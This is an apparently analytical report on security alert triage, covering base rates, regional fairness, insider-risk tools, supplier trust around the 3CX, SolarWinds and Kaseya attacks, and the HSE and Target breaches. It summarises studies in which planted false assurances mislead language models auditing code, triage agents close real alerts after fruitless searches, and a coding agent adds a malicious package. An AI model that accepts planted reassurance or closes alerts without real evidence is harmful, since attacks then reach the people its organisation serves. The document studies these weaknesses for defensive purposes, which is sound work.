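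In region A, the signal flags 100 innocent people and 9 intruders, so a flagged sign-in has an 8% chance of coming from an intruder. In region B, it flags 100 innocent people and 90 intruders, so the chance is 47%. If the firm pools the data from both regions, it finds 99 intruders among 299 flagged sign-ins, or 33%.

Two common standards of fairness conflict here. Equal calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each region, so a third of the people scored at 33% should be intruders in both A and B. Equal error rates require that the same share of innocent people lose access in each region and the same share of intruders get through. The pooled score gives equal error rates because the firm treats every flagged person alike, but it overstates the danger in A and understates it in B. Separate scores of 8% for A and 47% for B are calibrated, but with a suspension threshold of 20%,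 the firm suspends 100 innocent people in B and none in A, where it leaves nine flagged intruders active.

A better algorithm can't remove the conflict unless it makes no mistakes. A signal multiplies the odds of an intruder by the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate, which here is 90% to 1%, or 90. If those rates are the same in both regions but intruders are ten times as common in B, the odds after the signal must also be ten times as high in B. Equalizing the odds would require different error rates in the two regions. Alexandra Chouldechova published a general version of this result in 2017, in a study of risk scores used in American criminal justice.

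The table shows each score's results at two thresholds. The intruders left active include the one in A and the ten in B that the signal never flags.

| Threshold | Score | Innocent people suspended in A | Innocent people suspended in B | Intruders left active in A | Intruders left active in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignores region | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | Uses region | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
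| 40% | Ignores region | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 40% | Uses region | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The best argument for using region is that it reduces total harm. At a threshold of 20%, a missed intruder is four times as bad as a wrongful lockout. Ignoring region then causes harm equal to 244 wrongful lockouts, and using it causes harm equal to 180. Innocent people in B are no worse off, because the firm suspends them under both scores. The only change is that the firm stops suspending the 109 flagged people in A, who are each 92% likely to be innocent.

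At 40% the innocent people in B have a much stronger complaint. They would all keep their accounts if the firm ignored region, but 100 lose access when it uses region, because of what other people in their region did. They can't easily change where they live, and region is often a stand-in for nationality. In Britain, where our firm is based, the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so the firm might need a legal justification too. Using region still does less total harm, with 130 lockouts instead of 165, so anyone who objects has to argue that the distribution of harm also matters. Many people believe this about policing, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to employers too.

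The firm's figure of ten intruders in A may also be too low, because it includes only the ones it found. Suppose A really has 100 as well, but analysts rarely investigate alerts there. The firm would rate flagged sign-ins in A at 8%, leave 90 flagged intruders active, and probably find just as few the following year. Attackers can also rent an address in region A in minutes, and once enough of them do so, the firm is mostly penalising honest people in B.

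Better evidence about the individual often makes the dispute unnecessary. Suppose that among flagged sign-ins, 95% of intruders but only 5% of innocent people use a device the firm hasn't registered. A flagged person on an unregistered device is then 63% likely to be an intruder in region A and 94% likely in region B. On a registered device, the figures are 0.5% and 4.5%. Under either threshold, the firm now treats the two regions alike. It suspends five innocent people in each region and stops about 94 of the 99 flagged intruders. The score is calibrated, the error rates are equal, and the firm can keep using region because it no longer changes how anyone is treated.

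Extra authentication has a similar effect. If one innocent user in ten fails the check, as assumed earlier, requiring it of everyone flagged would lock out ten innocent people in each region. Region is therefore a reasonable ground for asking people to prove who they are, but a poor one for suspending them without asking.

### Baselines for new hires, teams and machines

An individual baseline avoids comparing people with others in their region, but a new employee doesn't have one. Vendors generally handle this by suppressing some alerts for new users. Entra turns off its detection of unfamiliar sign-in properties for at least a new user's first five days, and can turn it off again after a long absence, such as parental leave. Microsoft says Defender for Cloud Apps raises no alerts about new locations during an initial seven-day learning period.

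The learning period spares new staff false alarms while they set up their phones and laptops, but it also leaves their accounts less protected when they are least likely to recognise a fake message from the IT department. If an intruder is already using an account during this period, the intruder's behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

A triage agent can show the same leniency through its instructions. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for a group of cooperating agents that triage alerts. Under these prompts, the agents escalate an alert when an established user adds a new way of signing in, such as a phone, but not when a new user does. Almost every new hire adds a phone, so the event by itself is weak evidence. But an intruder who steals a new hire's password may add a phone too, and the instruction doesn't require the agents to check where the change came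 from. This one-line exception is a choice about how much risk new employees should carry.

Another method compares people with their peers. Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management looks for employees who might steal or leak data. It adds up how much each person has sent outside the organisation over 30 days and compares the total with the norm for the organisation or for a peer group. It forms peer groups from job titles, the reporting hierarchy and access to shared files. Microsoft's example is a salesperson who emails far more outsiders than the average employee, but no more than the rest of the sales team.

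Peer groups work well for people with many similar colleagues. A firm's only translator has no obvious peers and may look abnormal for sending translations to clients. A shared bad habit can also become the norm. If everybody in sales forwards client lists to their personal email, a salesperson who does so to steal them won't stand out.

Some accounts, called service accounts, are used by software rather than people. If one runs backups from the same server every night, a sign-in from elsewhere at noon is strong evidence of an attack. But no human is there to tap a security key, so the agent can't ask for further proof of identity before suspending the account, and a suspension might stop the backups or the payroll. An administrator who has been through such an outage will be tempted to stop monitoring service accounts altogether, which would let intruders use a powerful account unnoticed.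 It is better to keep monitoring these accounts, send the alerts to a human, and limit each account in advance to the servers it needs.

AI agents now have accounts too, and Purview has indicators in preview for risky agents. Agents' behaviour may vary as much as a person's, but they can't confirm their identity with a phone. It isn't clear yet what an agent's normal weekly activity looks like.

### Seniority

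Senior staff can get either more scrutiny or less, sometimes from the same vendor's products. Microsoft's guidance for Defender for Cloud Apps suggests excluding frequent travellers from its detection of activity from unusual countries. The exclusion isn't based on rank, but frequent travellers are often senior, and a director can more easily demand an exemption than a junior consultant can. Microsoft Purview, by contrast, has an optional "potential high impact user" setting that raises the risk scores of people who are high in the hierarchy, have many people reporting to them, hold powerful administrative roles or handle more sensitive content than others. A firm that used both products could exempt a director from the Defender detection and raise the same director's risk score in Purview.

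An exemption is worthwhile only if the time it saves outweighs the harm from the intrusions it causes the team to miss. Suppose ten directors each get two false challenges a month, and each challenge takes five minutes. Exempting them saves 20 hours a year. If a missed intruder does 100 hours of harm, as in the earlier example, the exemption is worthwhile only if it causes the team to miss fewer than one intrusion every five years. A director's account probably gives an intruder more access than the average account does, so the real limit is stricter. An exemption for one trip, with an end date, would prevent most of the annoyance with much less risk.

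It is reasonable for Purview to score senior staff higher, because a breach of a powerful account does more damage. But seniority mainly affects the harm from a missed attack and is weak evidence of whether an attack is happening, so it belongs in the cost ratio of the threshold formula. When a tool combines seniority with evidence of suspicious behaviour in a single "risk score", an analyst can't tell whether a high score means that someone is probably stealing data or that they are important. Purview does limit double counting by raising the score only once for somebody who is both a potential high-impact user and a member of an employer-defined priority group.

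Rank can also leave ordinary employees with less protection. The agents in *CORTEX* are instructed to escalate malicious commands in PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, only if the user is an administrator. They likewise escalate a guest account's activity only if the account has administrative powers, and they treat the alert as not actionable if they can't find the guest's record. This saves analysts' time for the accounts that could do the most damage. But intruders often start with an ordinary account and then gain access to more powerful ones, so by the time an administrator's account is running malicious commands, the easiest chance to stop the attack may have passed.

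### Resignations, poor reviews and angry messages

So far this section has been about whether somebody else is using an account. Insider-risk tools are used to judge whether the account's owner is dishonest, and they rely on quite different evidence.

Microsoft offers employers templates for Purview. As of July 2025, the template for data theft by departing users would start scoring a person when the employer's records showed a resignation or termination date, or when the person's account was deleted. The template for "risky users" could start after a poor performance review, a performance improvement plan or a change of job level such as a demotion. Employers supply this information by uploading a file from their personnel department in a format described in Microsoft's *Set up a connector to import HR data*.

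Purview can also search employees' messages for "employment stressor events", which include emotional outbursts, failure to take criticism and inability to work with a team. Microsoft reasons that such events can affect the behaviour of "initiators or targets of bad behavior". On this reasoning, someone bullied by a colleague may become a greater security risk. An employer who acted on that would be treating the victim as a suspect, even if the reasoning is correct.

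Employers make these choices, since by default Microsoft leaves every indicator off and hides users' names from investigators. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* page lists resignation dates, performance issues, sign-ins from new locations and visits to job-search websites among the signals the tool analyses. An unhappy employee who is looking for another job could trigger several of these signals without taking any files.

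The case for monitoring employees who resign is fairly strong. Suppose that in a company of 1,000 people, 100 leave each year, and two of them take client files, as does one of the 900 who stay. Reviewing the downloads of the 100 leavers would find two of the three thieves. But 98% of the leavers would be innocent, so a resignation can justify a closer look at large downloads but not an accusation.

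Poor reviews are weaker evidence. Microsoft's template descriptions give no figures for how often people with poor reviews steal data compared with their colleagues. A review also records a manager's opinion, and any prejudice in it passes into the security system, where it may look like an objective signal. A worker who reports a manager's misconduct might receive a bad review in retaliation, then trigger an alert by collecting documents to support the complaint.

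The information can be used outside the insider-risk team. Microsoft (2024) announced that employers could use a resignation date to set somebody's risk level in Adaptive Protection, a feature that tightens controls on people as their risk rises. Microsoft later said it planned a January 2026 general release of a feature that shows insider-risk summaries to analysts with the right permissions while they investigate alerts in Defender.

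Analysts and agents who see such a summary need to keep the two questions apart. Suppose the saleswoman had resigned the week before her account signed in from Japan. Her resignation makes it more likely that she is taking the client files herself, but it is almost no evidence about whether a stranger has her password. The right response also differs, because requiring a tap on her security key would expose a stranger, while a dishonest saleswoman would pass the check easily. An agent that gives a single verdict of "suspicious" could easily choose the wrong response.

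### North Korean remote workers

Some account owners are impostors from the first day. North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities, and they send their wages to their government, which is under international sanctions. Some have also stolen data and demanded money for it. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million. She kept many of the companies' laptops at her home, and the workers controlled them from abroad so that the workers appeared to be signing in from the United States.

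Location scoring performs badly against this scheme. The address is domestic, the device belongs to the company, and the sign-ins are consistent from week to week. A learning period makes the problem worse because only the impostor has ever used the account, so their habits become the baseline for normal behavior. The impostor can also pass any extra authentication because the company issued them the security key.

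A manager who has read about these cases may start to suspect Korean colleagues, or anyone who looks East Asian on a video call. Suppose a company has 1,000 remote staff, of whom two are North Korean impostors and 50 are honest people of East Asian descent. Even if both impostors appear to belong to that group, the company would have to investigate 50 honest people to find them. It would also miss any impostor who hires somebody else to appear on the calls. A rule that flags Korean names would do worse, because the workers in the Chapman case used the identities of real Americans.

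A company can look for more specific evidence, such as remote-control software or hardware on the laptops it issues, several laptops connecting from one house, or requests to send a laptop to an address that doesn't match the employee's documents. It can also check everyone's identity in person before granting access to sensitive systems. None of these checks requires guessing anyone's nationality, though in-person checks burden honest staff who live far from an office.

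### Do language models react to names and countries?

A triage agent may judge people by nationality even if nobody asks it to. An alert often contains a name, a country and file titles in the user's language, and a language model has learned associations with all of them. A direct test would give an agent alerts that differ only in the name or country. No such test seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

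The closest study, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 models pairs of emergency call transcripts that were identical except for one detail, such as Islamic dress, and asked for a priority on a five-level scale. It collected 19,800 answers in English and Mandarin. The detail changed the average priority by 0.015 of a level for violence in progress and by 0.207 for ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering near a monument.

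The direction of the bias also varied. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 of a level in English. When a man loitered near a monument, the same signs lowered it by 0.233, mostly because of large drops in a few models, including 1.67 levels in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models showed these biases even though their instructions were to consider only the incident itself. If triage agents behave similarly, the problem will be worst in doubtful cases like the saleswoman's, and an audit that averages over all alerts could miss it because the clear cases dilute it and opposite biases cancel out.

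Names had a much larger effect in a test on mortgage applications. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added deposits to bank statements, varying only the sender's name, and asked seven models which ones "could be of foreign origin". The models picked 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script the figure was 92.4%, but it fell to 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters. The models only had to judge whether a foreign origin was possible, and calling a deposit foreign isn't the same as calling it criminal. Still, an agent that has to decide whether activity is "foreign" might well make the same mistake with a username.

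Other studies varied the country mentioned in the prompt. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences that contained enough information for a correct answer, then swapped the names in them. The 16 models they tested tended to favour Western and wealthier countries, and larger models showed more bias. Red Sky Alliance's *Bias in the Machine* summarises an experiment in which models became less likely to agree with a text when told that a person from China had written it.

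The effect may be small when a task has a definite answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), replacing letters with names from seven nationality groups changed accuracy on logic problems by at most 4.7 percentage points for 23 of 29 models. Triage is more like an ambiguous emergency call than a logic problem, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

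Deleting the nationality field probably won't remove the bias. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that models could infer race from American voters' records with up to 84.7% accuracy, mainly from their names. Reading the agent's explanations may not reveal the bias either. In hiring tests, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and that telling them to avoid bias didn't reliably work. An auditor has to compare the agent's decisions on paired alerts instead.

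A designer can also limit the information the model receives. Replacing names with random codes removes little evidence, because a name rarely indicates an attack. Location is harder, since hiding it completely would remove real evidence, but ordinary software can compare the two sign-ins and pass on only the result. The agent would then receive the information that the saleswoman's account was in a new country 18 hours after its last sign-in, and that one flight could have covered the distance in that time, but not whether the country was Japan or Nigeria.

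## Trust in vendors and approved software

A familiar supplier can make an alert about a program seem less suspicious, much as a familiar location can for an alert about a person. Organisations can't inspect every update, so they have to trust some suppliers. They usually decide how far to trust a supplier long before any alert arrives and record the decision in a list or a setting. A triage agent may then receive that decision as if it were a fact about the program.

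### What each kind of approval proves

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that a publisher attaches to a program. If the signature is valid, somebody with access to the publisher's signing process almost certainly signed the program. The signature can't show that the publisher knew what was in the program, or that the program is safe.

A reputation score usually reflects how many machines run a file, how long it has been around and what else its publisher has released. A file that has run on a million machines for a year without trouble is probably harmless. A file released this morning has no such history, so a tool may rely on the publisher's record instead. An attacker who tampers with the publisher's update then benefits from that record.

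An approved-software list names programs that may run without further checks. Approving one exact version at a time is the narrowest option, but a firm with 200 programs that each update monthly would need 2,400 approvals a year, or 400 hours of work at ten minutes each. Approving everything from a publisher takes a few minutes and only has to be done once, but it also covers future updates that nobody has seen. Approving each version separately isn't much safer if staff approve new versions simply because they came from the usual publisher.

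Suppliers also ask customers to exclude whole folders from scanning. A database, for example, may open thousands of files an hour, and scanning each one slows it down. The request is decent evidence that scanning interferes with the product, but no evidence that every file in those folders belongs to it, now or in the future.

Contractors often have standing access, such as an administrator account that works at any hour. The contract shows that the customer agreed to this access, but it doesn't show who is using the account at a given moment or whether their commands relate to the job. Google's guide *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) recommends limiting contractors to defined roles, requiring extra authentication and auditing their access frequently.

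Most of this evidence is about a vendor's past behavior. It is least useful in a supply-chain attack, where intruders tamper with a vendor's product or systems to reach its customers.

### A week of alerts about 3CX

3CX makes business phone software and has more than 600,000 customers. On 22 March 2023, a SentinelOne security product began flagging a spike in suspicious behaviour by 3CX's desktop app (SentinelOne, 2023). By default, it quarantined the app, even though the app carried a valid 3CX signature. SentinelOne had therefore judged that suspicious behaviour should outweigh a signature, and that customers would rather lose an app than wait for an analyst to review it.

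Customers discussed "potential false-positive detections" on 3CX's forum, according to Sophos. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and sent customers to that company for help. ReversingLabs, a software security firm, later wrote that 3CX also advised users to add the app to their approved lists. 3CX was judging alerts about its own product, and the customers who asked about them were those whose phones had stopped working.

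3CX ran one check, submitting the update to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. None flagged it. According to ReversingLabs, 3CX then assumed the SentinelOne alert was a false positive. In SC Media's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*, chief executive Nick Galea also blamed the large number of such warnings and admitted the company should have taken this one more seriously.

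A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because new malware often matches nothing in any engine's records. Suppose 90% of newly tampered updates would pass the scan, along with 98% of harmless ones. If the chance that an update is malicious was 20% before the scan, a clean result lowers it only to 19%.

Many organisations and managed service providers reached the same conclusion as 3CX and approved the app. They judged that losing phone calls immediately was worse than the risk that SentinelOne was right. A provider that made this choice for all its clients could remove their protection in a single step, and the clients might never hear about it.

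*The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, reports that the company's product also blocked the app and that a customer complained, "You demolished my call center." The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out what the product had detected. Some customers overrode the block and "learned painful lessons", but the article, which promotes the product, doesn't report how many did so or what happened to them.

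On 29 March, the security firm CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the 3CX app, including a few cases in which attackers were manually controlling victims' machines. 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day and told customers to uninstall the app.

Huntress, which monitors computers for smaller businesses, was monitoring about 8,000 machines that ran 3CX software (Huntress, 2023). It sent out 2,783 incident reports about copies of the app that matched known malicious files. It could have isolated the affected machines automatically, but chose not to in case this took phone systems offline. The files were almost certainly malicious by then, so Huntress was making a pure value judgment, for thousands of machines at once, about whether a possible theft was worse than a possible loss of phones.

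The absence of alerts was also misleading, because the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. Elastic, another security vendor, warned that some users might see no alerts until then and told customers not to create exceptions for the alerts.

### What investigators found

3CX at first suspected a third-party library. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that 3CX hired to investigate, traced the attack to a trading program called X_TRADER. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, an employee installed the program on a personal computer in 2022. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had reportedly retired it in 2020, but the company's website still offered the installer, which had a valid signature and contained malware.

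The attackers stole the employee's work credentials and used them to enter 3CX's network two days after infecting the computer. They eventually reached the systems that built the Windows and Mac versions of the app. 3CX then signed an app that already contained the attackers' code. Huntress also found an encrypted payload inside a component that carried a Microsoft signature, so a valid signature doesn't always mean the publisher wrote everything in the file.

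MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise triggering another. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Trading Technologies objected to that description, saying it had never supplied software to 3CX. If so, 3CX could have vetted all its suppliers perfectly and still missed this compromise. It trusted an employee's valid credentials without knowing what else ran on the computer where the employee used them.

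MITRE says that the attack affected only a subset of systems and that the attackers later concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency firms. Most customers who approved the app may therefore have lost nothing. Their decision would look correct in hindsight, and an agent that learned from such outcomes would become more willing to approve the next tampered update.

### SolarWinds and Kaseya

In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into signed updates for Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the attack went undiscovered for roughly nine months. SolarWinds had advised customers on a support page to exclude Orion's folders from antivirus scanning so that the product would run well. No antivirus engine recognised the code at first, so it isn't clear how many attacks scanning would have caught. But customers who followed the advice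 had less chance of detecting the code later.

Exclusions mattered more directly in the Kaseya attack of July 2021. Kaseya made software that managed service providers used to administer their clients' computers. Attackers broke into providers' Kaseya servers and used them to send ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. Kaseya had told customers to exclude its working folders from scanning, and the attackers' files arrived in one of those folders. The attackers had not tampered with Kaseya's code. The businesses had trusted their providers with standing access, and most had probably never heard of Kaseya.

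All three attacks relied on trust that customers had granted for ordinary reasons, such as speed or convenience. For someone configuring an agent, the difference is that people dismissed the alerts in the 3CX case, whereas an exclusion can stop an alert from reaching the agent.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have often targeted open-source packages, which are free components that developers build into their own programs. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions. The package registry removed them within three hours. Attackers also still target installers and updates for end-user software. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a compromise of the update servers for the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025 and a compromise of the DAEMON Tools installers in early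 2026.

No public account seems to record what a triage agent concluded about an alert in any of these cases. In the closest example, North Korean attackers reportedly published malicious packages with a cryptocurrency theme, and an AI coding agent then helped add one of them to a legitimate trading project. A coding agent does a different job from a triage agent, but it also has to decide whether to trust software from an outside source.

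Some automated tools now delay updates simply because they are new. Since July 2026, Dependabot, which proposes package updates to developers, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version. That would have been long enough to avoid the malicious axios release, but it wouldn't have helped with 3CX, where a week passed between the first alerts and the public warning. A delay also works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime, and delaying security fixes would leave known flaws open for longer.

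### Most alerts about known suppliers are harmless

Vanderlee and Carrera have high confidence that tampering with vendors' own code or updates remains rare, so the preceding cases do not justify agents distrusting signed software. They found only a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage against a few chosen targets. By contrast, they cite a 1,444% rise in the number of malicious open-source packages identified between 2024 and 2025.

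Suppose 1,000 companies each get 500 alerts a year about signed software from known suppliers, and tampered updates cause 50 of those 500,000 alerts. Each alert then has a 0.01% chance of being real. On the earlier figures, escalating is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 0.5%, so an agent that knew nothing else should close them all.

The agent usually has other information as well. Suppose that 200 of the alerts concern an app that started behaving differently just after an update, on many companies' machines at once, and that 40 of the 50 real alerts are among them. Each of those 200 alerts has a 20% chance of being real. The other 160 come from harmless changes to an app or from faulty detection rules, which can also cause a sudden spike in alerts. Only about 1 in 50,000 of the remaining 499,800 alerts is real, so the agent can close those at less risk than before.

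A single customer's agent may not be able to see that other companies have the same problem. SentinelOne could see the spike in alerts across its customers, while each customer might have seen only a broken phone app. A security vendor could help customers' agents more by telling them how widespread an alert is than by sending a better reputation score.

Blocking the app could still be the wrong choice at a 20% probability of compromise. Suppose a call centre has 60 staff and would lose 480 hours of work if the app were blocked for a day. A missed compromise would do 1,200 hours more harm than one the centre stops. Under the threshold formula, the centre should block the app only if the probability is above 29%. But 3CX also had a web version, which it told customers to use after the attack. If the staff could switch to it in half an hour each, the centre would lose only 30 hours and the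 threshold would fall to 2.4%.

A business that depends on one supplier has good reason to tolerate more risk from that supplier, but also to prepare an alternative. Preparing an alternative is usually better, because otherwise the products the business needs most get the least protection, which gives attackers a strong reason to target them.

### Do language models believe reassurance too easily?

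A triage agent often sees an alarm alongside reassuring facts, such as a valid signature, an approved publisher and a clean scan. The best available evidence on how models respond to reassurance comes from code auditing. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether short C or C++ functions contained a vulnerability. Each function had a vulnerable and a patched version, so the correct answer was known.

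An analysis tool built for the study gave the models notes about each function. For the vulnerable versions, the researchers sometimes replaced a true warning with a false assurance, such as a claim that a particular line checks a value before the program uses it. For the patched versions, they sometimes added a false warning that a check was missing. They compared each verdict with the one the same model gave when it received true notes about the same operations. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

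True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, while false assurances reduced it substantially. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances, and the worst-affected models lost 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the missing check and found it.

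In the main set of functions, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When explicitly asked to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could identify most false assurances but usually didn't check them unless asked. Liu and Gao confirmed the general pattern on seven new models, although one of them, kimi-k2.6, flagged nearly everything and was barely affected by either kind of false note.

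They then tried several ways to make models more careful. The table shows how many vulnerable functions the models found when the notes contained false assurances.

| Intervention | Model and data | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, original functions | 64% | 82% |
| Rewrite assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new functions | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
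| Check claims separately and show the refuted ones | deepseek-chat, new functions | 54% | 66% |
| Check claims separately and show the refuted ones | qwen-plus, new functions | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

The rewritten notes looked less promising once the researchers tested them on new functions. Printing the source line beside a false claim didn't help, even when the line contradicted it. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and where the assurances were true, it made deepseek-chat miss more vulnerabilities. The separate check worked best, but it doubles the number of model calls, and the evidence that it works is solid for only one model.

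These results apply only partly to alert triage. A model could disprove the study's false assurances by reading a short function. In the 3CX case, the reassuring facts were true, since 3CX had signed the app and VirusTotal had found nothing. The mistake was to infer from these facts that the app was safe. Rechecking them would have confirmed them, so a useful check would also have to determine whether each fact rules out a tampered update.

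Triage agents can also search for more evidence, which the models in the study couldn't do, and most of the configurations tested ran without extended reasoning. Liu and Gao suggest that alarm triage is the safer use, because models tend to scrutinise alarms. This is only partly comforting, because deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances when it checked claims one by one. An agent with the same tendency would be good at clearing false positives but rather bad at recognising another supply-chain attack like the one on 3CX.

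Until somebody tests this on real alerts, it seems sensible to give an agent the specific fact, such as "3CX signed this file on 13 March", instead of the conclusion "trusted application". The conclusion appears to settle whether the file is safe, which the fact leaves open. How much evidence the agent then needs before closing the alert is a separate choice.

### Who benefits from trusting the supplier

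A software supplier has reasons to want agents to trust its products. A false positive brings it angry support calls and perhaps lost sales, while much of the harm from a missed attack falls on its customers. Even an honest supplier will therefore tend to choose a higher threshold for flagging its software than its customers would. The supplier knows what its software is supposed to do, so its opinion about an alert is still useful, but that opinion shouldn't be enough to close the alert.

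Security vendors can have a conflict of interest. Microsoft, for example, sells an agent that triages alerts and also publishes much of the software that those alerts concern. There is no evidence here that Microsoft favours its own products, and it probably understands them better than anyone. But a customer who sees only a score can't tell whether it reflects better knowledge or favouritism. The same problem arises when a vendor scores a business partner's products.

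Praise that looks independent may come from a company that sells to the vendor. The ReversingLabs article on 3CX's recovery quotes ReversingLabs' own chief trust officer, who calls 3CX's response "exceptional". ReversingLabs sells 3CX the technology that scans 3CX's software. The article discloses this, and the praise may be deserved, but an agent searching the web for 3CX's reputation could easily mistake the praise for a neutral opinion.

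The same defaults disadvantage small suppliers. Suppose a tool holds back any file that fewer than 1,000 machines have run. Dental software with 300 users would never pass, however careful its supplier was, while software with millions of users would pass within minutes of each release. The tampered 3CX app would have passed too. An update to popular software is less likely to be malicious, but if it has been tampered with, it harms far more people before anyone notices.

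A customer can help a small supplier without trusting it blindly. The customer can approve only the exact file it has tested, limit the approval to the machines that need the file, set an expiry date, and leave behavioural detection on. The same rule would suit a large supplier, though it would take more work because large suppliers release updates more often. A firm that can't do that much work could apply the rule only to software that runs with administrator privileges or on machines that hold client files.

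## Closing an alert: how much evidence, and who checks?

The people who suffer most from a wrongly closed alert often don't work for the organisation that closed it. Two attacks from before SOCs had language-model agents show who these people are and how the mistakes happen. People and conventional security software made every decision in both cases, but anyone who lets an agent close alerts also has to decide how much evidence is enough.

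### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, and demanded a ransom. They had been inside the network for eight weeks. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, describes the warnings that appeared in those weeks. It identifies hospitals only by letter.

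| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software on the first infected computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use | The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the tools without blocking them |
| 7 May | The software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers | HSE staff didn't notice until their security supplier contacted them on 12 May |
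| 10 May | Hospital C asked its own security supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts | The supplier replied that "the risk is low here" because the antivirus software had handled the threat |
| 12 May | The HSE's supplier reported alerts on two servers | The HSE ran the scans that the supplier requested |
| 12 May | Hospital A reported that its network was compromised and that the attack seemed to come from the HSE | The HSE investigated and concluded that Hospital A was the source |
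| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart servers |

The advice to Hospital C was wrong in two ways. The antivirus software had failed to quarantine the files, so it had not handled the threat. Even if it had succeeded, whoever put a ransomware group's tool on the hospital's systems could have done so again. The HSE's conclusion about Hospital A is just as hard to understand. If Hospital A had been the source, that would have been an emergency too, but the HSE didn't call in outside investigators.

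PwC says the response was weak because the HSE lacked expertise and had no procedure for handling security incidents. The HSE had about 15 full-time-equivalent security staff, including two students, for more than 70,000 devices. Nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock, and no senior manager was responsible for security.

These were partly choices about money. A health service that hires security analysts has less to spend on nurses, and the HSE's IT budget was under 1% of its total budget of nearly €22 billion. Monitor mode was also a choice. It avoids the risk of blocking a program that a ward depends on, but it is reasonable only if somebody reads what the software records.

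Patients suffered much of the harm. On the morning of the attack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Some cancer patients were in the middle of treatment, and their hospitals couldn't open the treatment plans, so they couldn't safely continue without new scans. Maternity hospitals lost access to patients' histories. One surgeon phoned a GP to ask where a patient was, when the patient had already had the operation.

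Emergency care continued, and the attackers released a decryption key after six days, but recovery took more than four months. PwC found too little data to measure the harm to patients, partly because the pandemic was also disrupting care.

Two organisations acted on the warnings. Hospital A hired incident responders and reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts. Ireland's Department of Health installed new detection software, which blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC thinks the HSE could probably have prevented the widespread encryption by responding in the same way.

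If each password reset took 20 minutes, Hospital A's response took 1,500 hours of staff time, for a warning that might have been false. Hospital A kept the ransomware out, but its patients still lost treatment because people elsewhere had mishandled warnings. It was one of the five centres where radiotherapy stopped, presumably because it relied on national systems that the HSE had shut down.

### Target, 2013

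In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press reports and expert analyses, describes how a FireEye detection product sent urgent alerts each time the thieves installed software to move the data out. The first alert came on 30 November, two days before any data left. Target's security team didn't act on the alerts and hadn't allowed the product to delete malicious software automatically.

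Target's finance chief later testified that staff had evaluated some of the activity, according to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, so at least some of the warnings reached a person who decided not to act, as happened with 3CX. Turning off automatic deletion was apparently normal. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that most FireEye customers did so because false alarms could halt email and web traffic. As with monitor mode at the HSE, avoiding that kind of harm meant that stopping a real attack depended on whoever read the alerts.

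### What agents do before they close an alert

A current AI agent would probably have recognised Cobalt Strike, and agents can work overnight. But they can also close alerts for bad reasons. The best evidence is ALERT-BENCH, an October 2026 test in which Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often close real alerts after searches that return nothing. The test replays four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM, and 225 of its 1,247 alerts belonged to an attack.

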